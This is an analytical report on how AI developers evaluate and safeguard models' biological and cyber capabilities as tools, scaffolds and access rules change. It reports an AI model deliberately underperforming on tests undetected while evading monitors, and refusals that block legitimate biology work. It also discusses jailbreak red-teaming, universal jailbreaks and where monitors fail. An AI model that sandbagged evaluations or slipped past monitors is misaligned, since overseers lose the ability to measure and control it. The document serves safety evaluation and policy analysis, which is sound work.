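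The companies could not have waited for this result. The trial ended in August 2025, after both designations, and the paper appeared the following February. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by someone who worked on it, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running. A company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

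METR's account recommends running large trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. Introducing them early gives a company time to reduce the number of harmless questions its classifiers block. This approach seems right for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can tighten or relax the safeguards later. It works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the model if the next trial shows a serious risk.

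Anthropic has continued to run human trials, but the later ones concern more skilled users. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology trial aimed at the next higher threshold. No laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' appears to have been published for agents or for the models of 2026.

### Separating the tools from the model

All of these trials compared people who had AI with people who had none. To measure what the tools add, researchers would need to give one group a model with its tools on and another the same model with its tools off. Both groups should keep their own internet access, as a real novice would. A third group with only internet access would show how much of the total uplift comes from the model without tools.

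Researchers comparing tools would have to keep the rest of the configuration fixed for the whole trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, which made sense for a study of AI in general but would ruin a comparison of tools.

Such a trial would probably need to be larger than any so far, because adding tools to a model is likely to make less difference than giving AI to a person who has none. Suppose 6.6% of novices completed the core laboratory tasks with the model alone, and adding tools doubled that to 13.2%. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test. Together, the two groups would be more than four times the size of the 2025 trial.

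Computer-based tasks would be cheaper. Each participant could do several with tools and several without, in random order, which would remove much of the variation between people from the comparison. In the laboratory, researchers could count completed steps as well as final successes, since so few beginners finish.

The study must also give participants a chance to benefit from the tools. They need more than five minutes per question and enough practice to use the agent well, and they should have to find the important papers themselves. If the researchers give everyone the right paper, access to a browser won't appear to help.

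The researchers would run the comparison with the safeguards off and again with them on. If tools helped a great deal without the safeguards but very little with them, the developer would have good evidence that its safeguards were blocking the extra help.

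## Tests of the safeguards with the agent's tools switched on

No developer appears to have published a test of its safeguards with the agent's tools switched on. The evidence on whether safeguards work comes instead from tests of the filters and from specialists paid or invited to attack them.

### What a designation switches on

ChatGPT agent's High designation brought refusal training, two monitors, account bans and a process for repairing weaknesses. All of these rely on a classification of biological content that OpenAI wrote with outside experts. The top category is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. The next, high-risk dual-use biology, covers any help that would meaningfully advance work on designing, altering, growing or using a self-replicating biological agent. The lowest is general scientific explanation. The faster monitor, a topic classifier, picks out text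 about biology, and the slower one, a reasoning model, then assigns that text to these categories.

OpenAI assumed that some attacks would succeed after launch. Its bug bounty invites selected researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that reliably defeats a system's safeguards across many questions. A repair team watches social media and the product's traffic for jailbreaks. The team can patch the monitors, revise the policy or request further training for the model.

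When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it turned on controls against weight theft and real-time classifiers for inputs and outputs. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards, so they can't stop an answer, but Anthropic says they perform better because no customer is waiting for them. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic offers $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

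In the same document, Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic thought the remaining risk was low because an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because jailbroken models tend to give worse answers.

### New places to check

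A filter on a chatbot can check what the user types and what the model replies, but an agent takes many steps in between. If someone asks an agent for a short history of a disease, it might open a paper full of laboratory detail, copy parts of it into its notes and then write a harmless summary. A filter that checked only the request and the summary would miss the laboratory detail. Agents also act through their tool calls, so blocking the last message is too late if an earlier call has already placed an order.

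OpenAI's monitors cover tool calls as well as messages, but the company does not say whether they also check every page a tool retrieves. OpenAI acknowledges that a user might briefly see disallowed information before the monitor blocks the answer, because ChatGPT agent displays its progress as it works. The company believed that such information would seldom be detailed enough to cause harm, but it published no measurement of this.

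FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for OpenAI. It saw an advantage in monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use as they happen, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can take into account what the model is trying to do. But it also warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on this monitoring that it could become a single point of failure.

Relying on a model's written reasoning to monitor it looks riskier with newer models. The reasoning is less useful to a monitor if the model can control what appears there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra did so in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. UK AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring.

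### How much each layer catches

OpenAI tested the refusal training separately from the monitors. A safe response could be a refusal or a general answer without practical detail. On difficult prompts from specialists with biosafety PhDs, the agent's release candidate responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On adversarial prompts resembling real traffic, the rates were 96.9% and 90.5%. About one in eight of the agent's responses to the specialists' prompts would therefore have needed another safeguard to stop it. A comparison with o3 would have been more useful, because o3 is more closely related to the agent.

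A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For the topic classifier, any conversation about biology counts as dangerous.

| Monitor | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, in ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons or high-risk dual-use content, in hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

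Suppose the reasoning monitor checks 1,000 conversations about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. With a recall of 0.838, it flags about 84 of the dangerous ones and misses about 16. Its precision of 0.647 is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, so it flags about 130 in total and blocks about 46 harmless ones.

The topic classifier's misses are more serious than its false alarms, because a missed conversation never reaches the second monitor, while a false alarm only sends a conversation on to it. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted that about a quarter of what it passed on would be about something else.

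If the two monitors' errors were independent, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous content. With the refusal rate from the harder test included, the share getting past all three layers would be (1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.804), or about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the three figures come from different test sets. The true share could be lower, because the reasoning monitor's test was deliberately hard and the system checks each conversation at several points. It could also be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the monitors too.

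Someone who needed dozens of answers would have almost no chance of getting them all if each had an independent 2.4% chance of getting past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a strategy that works on one question will probably work on the next. Both companies therefore focus more on universal jailbreaks than on single bad answers.

### What over-blocking costs biologists

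OpenAI chose high recall knowing that the monitors would sometimes block safe uses. In the hard test, about 35% of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong. That is a share of its flags, not of all the questions biologists ask. In the example above, it wrongly blocks 46 of 900 harmless conversations, or about 5%.

Precision also depends on how rare dangerous conversations are. If one conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, then out of every 10,000 conversations it would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 500 harmless ones. The real number of harmless conversations blocked should be much smaller, because ordinary questions are easier to classify than the borderline cases in OpenAI's test, but OpenAI did not publish that number.

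Precision doesn't measure how much legitimate work the policy blocks on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that high-risk dual-use biology includes research on vaccines and medicines. If the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's detailed question, the test counts that as a correct decision. An agent's user may also lose a long task partway through. Special access should relieve some of this, but only for biologists who pass vetting.

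Anthropic's classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where a question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer. They also blocked 64.6% of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge and everything from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic never aimed for 100% on the two public tests, which leave out the most dangerous material. The virology figure is reassuring when the person asking is a malicious novice, but it also means the classifiers would probably block a virologist's question about a failed experiment.

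By early 2026, Anthropic had considerably reduced both the computing costs and the refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the original research system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), says that increases of this size had limited the system's practical use. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

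The new design resembles OpenAI's. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange based on the model's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because a flag at that stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

A rate of one refusal in 2,000 harmless queries is an average that includes people asking about recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If 1% of harmless queries concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, biologists would have 5% of their queries refused. Developers would show the burden on biologists better if they published a separate rate for them.

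### What outside attackers found

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 specialists with biosafety PhDs to attack it while it was using web browsing and other tools. They made 179 submissions. They thought the agent had behaved unsafely in 110 of them, and that the other 69 were safe but worth reviewing. Of those 69, 25 were complaints that the agent had refused something harmless.

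Sixteen of the 179 conversations the specialists submitted exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that in each case it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the real number of failures could be anything up to 16. These figures also don't show how often attacks succeeded, because the specialists submitted only the conversations they thought worth sending.

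FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers of protection but not all of them. It considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

UK AISI found more serious problems over four rounds of testing and repair, identifying seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. Its testers had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to share the updated system for further testing. The system card therefore reports the repairs but no outside confirmation that they worked.

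OpenAI also used the attacks to test its account bans. It ran two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester, and staff then banned their accounts. This was a fairly easy test, because people who attack a system all day stand out from ordinary users.

Anthropic published more about how much effort an attack takes. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers were less detailed on average than those from a helpful-only model, partly because people moved on once they had enough to pass.

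These results come from classifiers that predate the ones protecting Opus 4. The deployed versions are smaller and are meant to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warns that they may be less robust. The challenge also tested answers to questions rather than an agent that gathers material through a series of tool calls.

### Whether results from o3 and prototypes carry over

UK AISI began its work on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the 16 specialists used early versions of the agent's monitors. The product later changed, but these results are still relevant because the seven attacks kept working as OpenAI moved from one system to the next.

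Resistance to attacks is less likely to carry over, and an attack that fails on o3 might succeed on an agent with more tools, because the test on o3 didn't cover the additional tool calls and displayed work. The specialists' tests are more relevant here because they had the tools switched on. But a later change to the monitors could have fixed one weakness and introduced another. The most convincing check would have been for UK AISI to repeat its attacks, and try new ones, on the configuration that customers received.

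A planned check can fail because of a simple technical problem. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final safeguards.

The biology tests of GPT-5.5 show why the whole configuration should be tested. Persistent expert attackers got the model itself to fail, but the monitor caught the high-priority cases, and OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all the serious jailbreaks it had verified. Testing the model alone would have made the product look less safe than it was, and testing it with a stronger monitor than customers received would have made it look safer.

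### Keeping old failures as tests

Regression testing means re-running earlier tests after a change, to check that safeguards still work and that capability has not risen unnoticed. OpenAI's test of its reasoning monitor, which gave a recall of 0.838, included conversations that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, which made the test harder than everyday traffic. Such conversations are useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned, but they can't show whether there is a new one.

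Anthropic re-ran attacks from an early bug bounty against its release candidate. The older system stopped 93.1% of them and the new one stopped 98.3%, cutting misses by three quarters. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the older system in thousands of hours of attacks, yet it still missed about 7% of this set.

A second experiment comes closer to testing unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from past attacks by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of harmless, advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A company that re-ran only the attacks would have recorded a twentyfold improvement and missed the increase in false alarms for biologists. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding harmless biology to the training data.

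Safeguards also need checking when a company moves them to another product. ChatGPT agent inherited much from Operator, and OpenAI compared the two on risks outside biology. In one test of attacks that try to make the agent fetch and leak private data, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. It correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, compared with 98%. It did better than Operator on some other tests, so a single overall score could have hidden the declines.

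### Comparable safeguards in 2026

Anthropic reports that attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on its newer classifiers and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's models improved sharply in September:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
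| OpenAI: safe responses to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| OpenAI: stored jailbreaks resisted, severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | – | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | – | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI tested the model without its monitors, while SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. Results on the stored jailbreaks exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its older models. Astra's 98.2% is still impressive, since half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

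Astra looks nearly perfect on OpenAI's severe requests, but in SecureBio's test it answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused. The two organisations used different questions and may disagree about which requests should be refused. When it tested Sol, SecureBio had also cautioned that the answers that get past the safeguards vary in risk. Both sets of results show that the extra safety had a downside. In SecureBio's test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

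OpenAI also re-ran known jailbreaks on Astra and found no material decline, although most of the detail it gives concerns cybersecurity. Some of its newer monitors read the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has to retrain them for each model because the patterns differ. A new scaffold around the same model doesn't create that problem, but it can change the other monitors' inputs.

When OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, at the end of September, it compared the safeguards in the new scaffold with those in Codex, its coding scaffold. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack simulation in both. They blocked 87.5% of requests for high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. OpenAI says dots have the same biological safeguards as its other Astra products, but it published no such comparison for biology.

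## Later launches with the same model and different settings

With dots, OpenAI put an existing model in a new scaffold. A month later, on 30 October 2026, it released the same model as GPT-Rosalind-6, changing only which requests the model refuses and who can use it. GPT-Rosalind-6 is for biology and drug development, and is available only to organisations that OpenAI has approved. According to Infobae, it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training data or further fine-tuning.

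OpenAI had already trained Astra with an adjustable limit on its refusals, so that it could make the model stricter with users it considered high-risk. A similar control, set to be less strict, might explain how GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses less without new training.

### How refusals hid what Astra knew

The effect is clearest on the multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI asked the model each question 32 times and graded its most frequent answer.

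| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, counting refusals as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Correct, counting refusals as right | – | 85.0% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 15 points higher than Astra, although the two have identical weights. It answered about 20 more questions in every hundred and seems to have got about 15 of them right, using knowledge that was also in Astra.

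Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 30 and gets 60 of the other 70 right. Its plain score is 60%, but its real ability lies somewhere between 60% and 90%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI reports the top of that range, which it calls a refusal-adjusted score. This is an upper estimate because it counts every refused question as correct, even though the model got one in seven of the others wrong.

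SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. This method works only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If the model refuses mainly the specialised questions, 86% may be too high as well. By this method, Astra would score roughly 89% on the Gryphon questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 roughly 86%, about what one would expect from the same weights.

The published figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 don't quite add up, since 78.3 plus 9.4 is 87.7, not 85.0. This is probably because the model attempts each question 32 times and is graded on its most frequent answer. If it answers a question correctly 20 times and refuses it 12 times, the question counts as correct, but the 12 refusals still raise the refusal rate. Adding the two figures would therefore count part of that question twice.

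OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on this test is 80%, between the plain score and the adjusted one. GPT-Rosalind-6 needed only about a quarter of the disputed questions right to reach it, which it could have managed by guessing if each question has four options. The model very probably belongs above the threshold, but the 85% score doesn't prove it.

The upper estimate is sensible for deciding whether to keep a model's safeguards, but it is a poor way to compare models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. It also corrects only for open refusals. The marking software counts a vague or deliberately wrong answer as a lack of ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. Testing a helpful-only model avoids open refusals, but doesn't guarantee that the model is doing its best.

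The adjustment does not always change the decision. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 unpublished questions about failed laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjustment. Both scores exceed the threshold of 36.4%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile.

### Why the label stayed at High

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biology tests, four for the High designation and four for Critical. After adjustment for refusals, the model passed the threshold on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI kept the High designation. It also kept Astra's Critical designation for cybersecurity.

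The outcome was hardly in doubt, because loosening a model's refusals can't make it less capable, and the adjusted score is meant to remove the effect of refusals. A perfect adjustment would have given Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 the same score. The decision still helps with the question of whether ChatGPT agent's label belonged to the model or the product, which OpenAI left open in July 2025. Here, Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 had the same weights and received the same label.

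They therefore provide no evidence that a GPT-Rosalind-6 customer can get much more help than an ordinary Astra user. Both products are designated High, although Astra refuses three times as many of the Gryphon questions as GPT-Rosalind-6.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it replaced. The score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomics, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists. Only the older model had extra training in the life sciences, so most of the gain presumably came from moving to a stronger general model. Customers may get lower scores, because OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it had tried and ran the genomics test in a different configuration from the one customers use.

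### Vetting in place of refusals

OpenAI judges each question when it relies on refusals, and the organisation behind the person asking when it relies on vetted access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how vetted access worked for the older model, released in June. OpenAI trained that model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and called controlled access "the primary safeguard". The model was still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did not use the real-time monitors that block answers on its general products. Instead, it used automated classifiers and other warning signs to find misuse, had specialists review some cases, and could restrict or withdraw a customer's access.

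Applicants must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, sound governance, and control over who can log in. OpenAI also checks that non-government applicants are real businesses. Government bodies apply separately, for approved work such as biodefence and preparing for epidemics. Customers must guard against misuse by insiders and give access only to staff who need it.

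GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same eligibility rules. Infobae reports that customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. Customers can't use the model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab, but they can use it through the Work and Codex features or, with separate approval, through OpenAI's programming interface. Through Codex, they can get both the looser refusals and an agent's tools.

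GPT-Rosalind-6 is still stricter than its predecessor, which refused only 1.8% of the Gryphon questions. OpenAI trained the older model specifically to answer such questions, while the new one kept Astra's training. Customers who upgraded may have found that the better model refused more of their work.

Vetting suits the High level, which concerns novices. A novice with bad intentions is unlikely to hold an account at an approved drug company, and the scientists who do hold accounts are the people filters block most often. Vetting suits the Critical level much less well, because that level concerns experts, and approved organisations employ many of them. OpenAI lists insiders among the threats it considers. A stolen account would also give an outsider the same help its owner gets.

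The number of people with access also matters, and it has probably grown. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) announced on 11 September that the series was leaving its research preview and opening to eligible organisations worldwide. Each approved organisation adds accounts that its own staff have to supervise.

If a developer turns off its filters for vetted customers, the model's own refusals matter more, and they can change between versions. With its biological filters off, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost nothing on the DNA-screening test. SecureBio had seen earlier pre-release models refuse every request under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the change, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

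A test of the ordinary product would have missed the problem, because the production filters hid it. SecureBio pointed out that attackers might get past the classifiers and that a developer might turn the classifiers off for trusted customers. A developer that plans a product for vetted customers should therefore test the model with its filters off before launch.

### How High became the default

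OpenAI launched GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the High designation to the reasoning version, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and again acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that the model could seriously help a novice. GPT-5 was a general model, so the precaution was no longer limited to a particular agent.

By June 2026, OpenAI was using firmer language. It wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability", though it also still described "treating" the launch as High. The firmer wording was based on automated tests. OpenAI had still not published a trial in which novices did better at laboratory work with one of its models, so the evidence about novices had changed less than the wording suggests.

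When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it treated all three models in the family as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and least expensive.

Once the underlying model is designated High, a new agent feature no longer needs its own decision at that level. ChatGPT agent had its own system card and designation. Dots, which run continuously and are arguably more independent, are covered in an appendix to Astra's card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the models GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra as addenda.

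Treating each new product as High by default lets OpenAI assume it needs safeguards, without having to argue about whether a particular browser or connector makes the model dangerous. But High covers everything from a model that might help a novice slightly to one that falls just short of Critical, so a tool could add a good deal of capability without changing the label.

### What still leads to new tests

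OpenAI has continued to test models whose label was unlikely to change. It re-ran the biology tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 after changing only refusals and access. It ran new biology tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because the model had new biology training, but reused GPT-5.5's assessment for AI self-improvement, which the new training did not cover.

Developers have treated changes to the reasoning budget less consistently. GPT-5's "pro" setting ran the same reasoning model with more computing power, working on a question in parallel. OpenAI considered the safety results for the standard setting a strong guide to the pro setting and did not repeat the tests. Skipping the repeat may be reasonable for tests of whether a model gives harmful answers, but it would be risky for tests of capability.

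GPT-5.5 Pro runs with roughly ten times the reasoning budget of the standard model, and OpenAI expected it to outperform the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas, including virology. In those areas, a customer might gain more from a larger reasoning budget than from a model with specialist training, even though the larger budget doesn't change the model's weights.

A new biology test can raise the label from High only if the result reaches Critical, though it can also reveal a weak safeguard or show how quickly capability is rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still covers the High and Critical tests in separate sections, but only the Critical tests can now affect a decision that OpenAI hasn't yet made.

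### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this in September. In the meantime, it encrypted the saved versions of the model and monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI applied these precautions inside the company before there was a public product.

The deciding evidence came from a direct test in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra succeeded against both. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

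This test also used a powerful configuration, with Astra running in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The security firm Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the two tests of Astra used different targets, comparing them can't show that the extra tools were decisive, but it does suggest that a developer could miss a Critical capability by testing a weaker setup.

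Biology offers no equivalent test, because nobody can safely ask a model to create a dangerous pathogen and see whether it works. OpenAI uses harmless or less dangerous prediction tasks instead:

| What the model has to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | – | 0.600 |
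| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which mammals' cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | – | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the thresholds, and it scored about the same as the previous model on two of the three tasks where they were compared. The results show no sign of the jump OpenAI saw in cybersecurity. The helpful-only model did better on two tasks and worse on one, so refusals probably did not lower the scores much.

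The thresholds are tentative, however. OpenAI set the last three partly through a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise its methods. Its stated thresholds for two older tests have also varied. In June, it proposed 50% as the level of concern on a protein-binding test and 80% on a DNA-design test. In September, it gave the past thresholds as 30% and 90% and retired both tests.

Tools could matter more for these tasks than for the Gryphon questions. OpenAI lets the model use Python and web search on the gene-therapy task, and Python and specialised biology software on the evolution task. Better software might raise either score even if the model's weights stayed the same, but OpenAI did not publish results without the tools.

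The main open question about biological capability now concerns the Critical level. OpenAI is developing four detailed scenarios for that level. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped identify the main bottlenecks, including new ideas for threats, novel design and laboratory automation.

Early results on whether the model can come up with new threats are fairly reassuring. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get such ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known biology into anything creative or novel. The experts were simulating someone without specialised knowledge who asks open-ended questions, so the exercise is weaker evidence of what an expert could get by steering the model closely.

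Laboratory automation is harder to judge. In the simulated workflow with harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over the equivalent of several weeks of real work, without guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. OpenAI has not set a threshold for this test. But its definition of Critical covers connected equipment, so connecting an unchanged model to a real automated laboratory is probably the tool change most likely to move it up a level.

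## Developers' rules for re-testing after a change of tools

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would determine whether the company had to re-test a model before connecting it to an automated laboratory. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in the autumn of 2026. It covers changed products in about half a page, and much depends on how OpenAI interprets a few adjectives.

### What OpenAI's framework covers

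The framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if OpenAI thinks it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks that go with that threshold. Because the rule is about deployments, a product can fall under it even if the weights are the same as before. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
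- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", if the change means that the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies
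- incremental updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one), with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

OpenAI gives no numerical threshold in any of the examples. It doesn't define how large an increase is "substantial" or which features are "significant", so two careful people could disagree about whether a browser qualifies. In the last example, nobody can know that an update has raised capability unexpectedly until someone measures it, and OpenAI doesn't explain who would measure an update that nobody expected to matter.

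If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already placed below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This exemption doesn't extend to models derived from a High one. It was broad in April 2025, when OpenAI had not yet designated any model High in biology, but it is much narrower now that OpenAI treats even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model as High.

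Those models can usually rely on another provision. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so most launches should need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing. This is sensible, since there is no point in building a new biology monitor for every product. But combined with the general rule, it could let a model become much more dangerous without a new assessment. Suppose a new tool takes a model from just above High to halfway between High and Critical. The model has no plausible chance of reaching Critical, and a Safeguards Report already covers High, so the general rule would not require OpenAI to assess the change. The third example is the main protection against this, because a tool that powerful ought to make the old reports out of date.

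The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs.

OpenAI can avoid some re-testing by testing more thoroughly the first time. Its rules call for the highest settings and the best scaffolds available, so a model already tested with a good browser may not need another capability test when customers get a worse one. This doesn't work for tools built after the test. For those, OpenAI commits only to watching for better scaffolds and prompting techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed".

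### Anthropic's triggers in 2025

Under the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a new full assessment. The triggers were a gain equivalent to four times the effective computing power, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, since the last full assessment. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that a full assessment was warranted.

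Comparing a new model with the last fully assessed model, instead of the previous release, ensures that small gains are counted together. Three updates that each improved test results as much as 1.6 times the computing power would have done would not have crossed the threshold individually, but together they would have, since 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1. OpenAI's argument about accumulated gains in July 2025 used the same idea, but its framework has no such calculation.

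Neither of Anthropic's triggers for re-testing mentioned tools. Adding a browser counted toward either only if it raised the scores enough, and Anthropic could learn that only by running the tests with the browser on. The policy also allowed preliminary assessments of existing models "as needed", which still required someone to judge when they were needed.

The six-month trigger was cruder but had the advantage that it would eventually have caught a new tool even if nobody had noticed that the tool mattered. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of these improvements. Suppose Anthropic had given Opus 4 a much better browser in July 2025, two months after its full assessment. If the automated scores had stayed below the threshold and the officer had done nothing, the next full assessment would have been due around November, four months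 after customers got the browser.

Anthropic also tried to account for later improvements in its full assessment. Staff could leave a model on the baseline protections only if they judged it unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A browser was not a surprising advance by 2025, so a good assessment should already have accounted for one.

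### Risk Reports in place of triggers

Under version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how someone might misuse them, which protections are in place and how much risk remains overall. These reports could detect a change of tools more easily than the old triggers could, because they assess the protections along with the model.

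Anthropic had found its fixed thresholds harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. It also noted that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, when it wrote the first version. They can now browse, run code and use computers, and Anthropic says each new ability brought new risks.

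Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In the July version, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models could help novices make known weapons have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover theft of the weights and use of "product surfaces", the products and interfaces through which people reach the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

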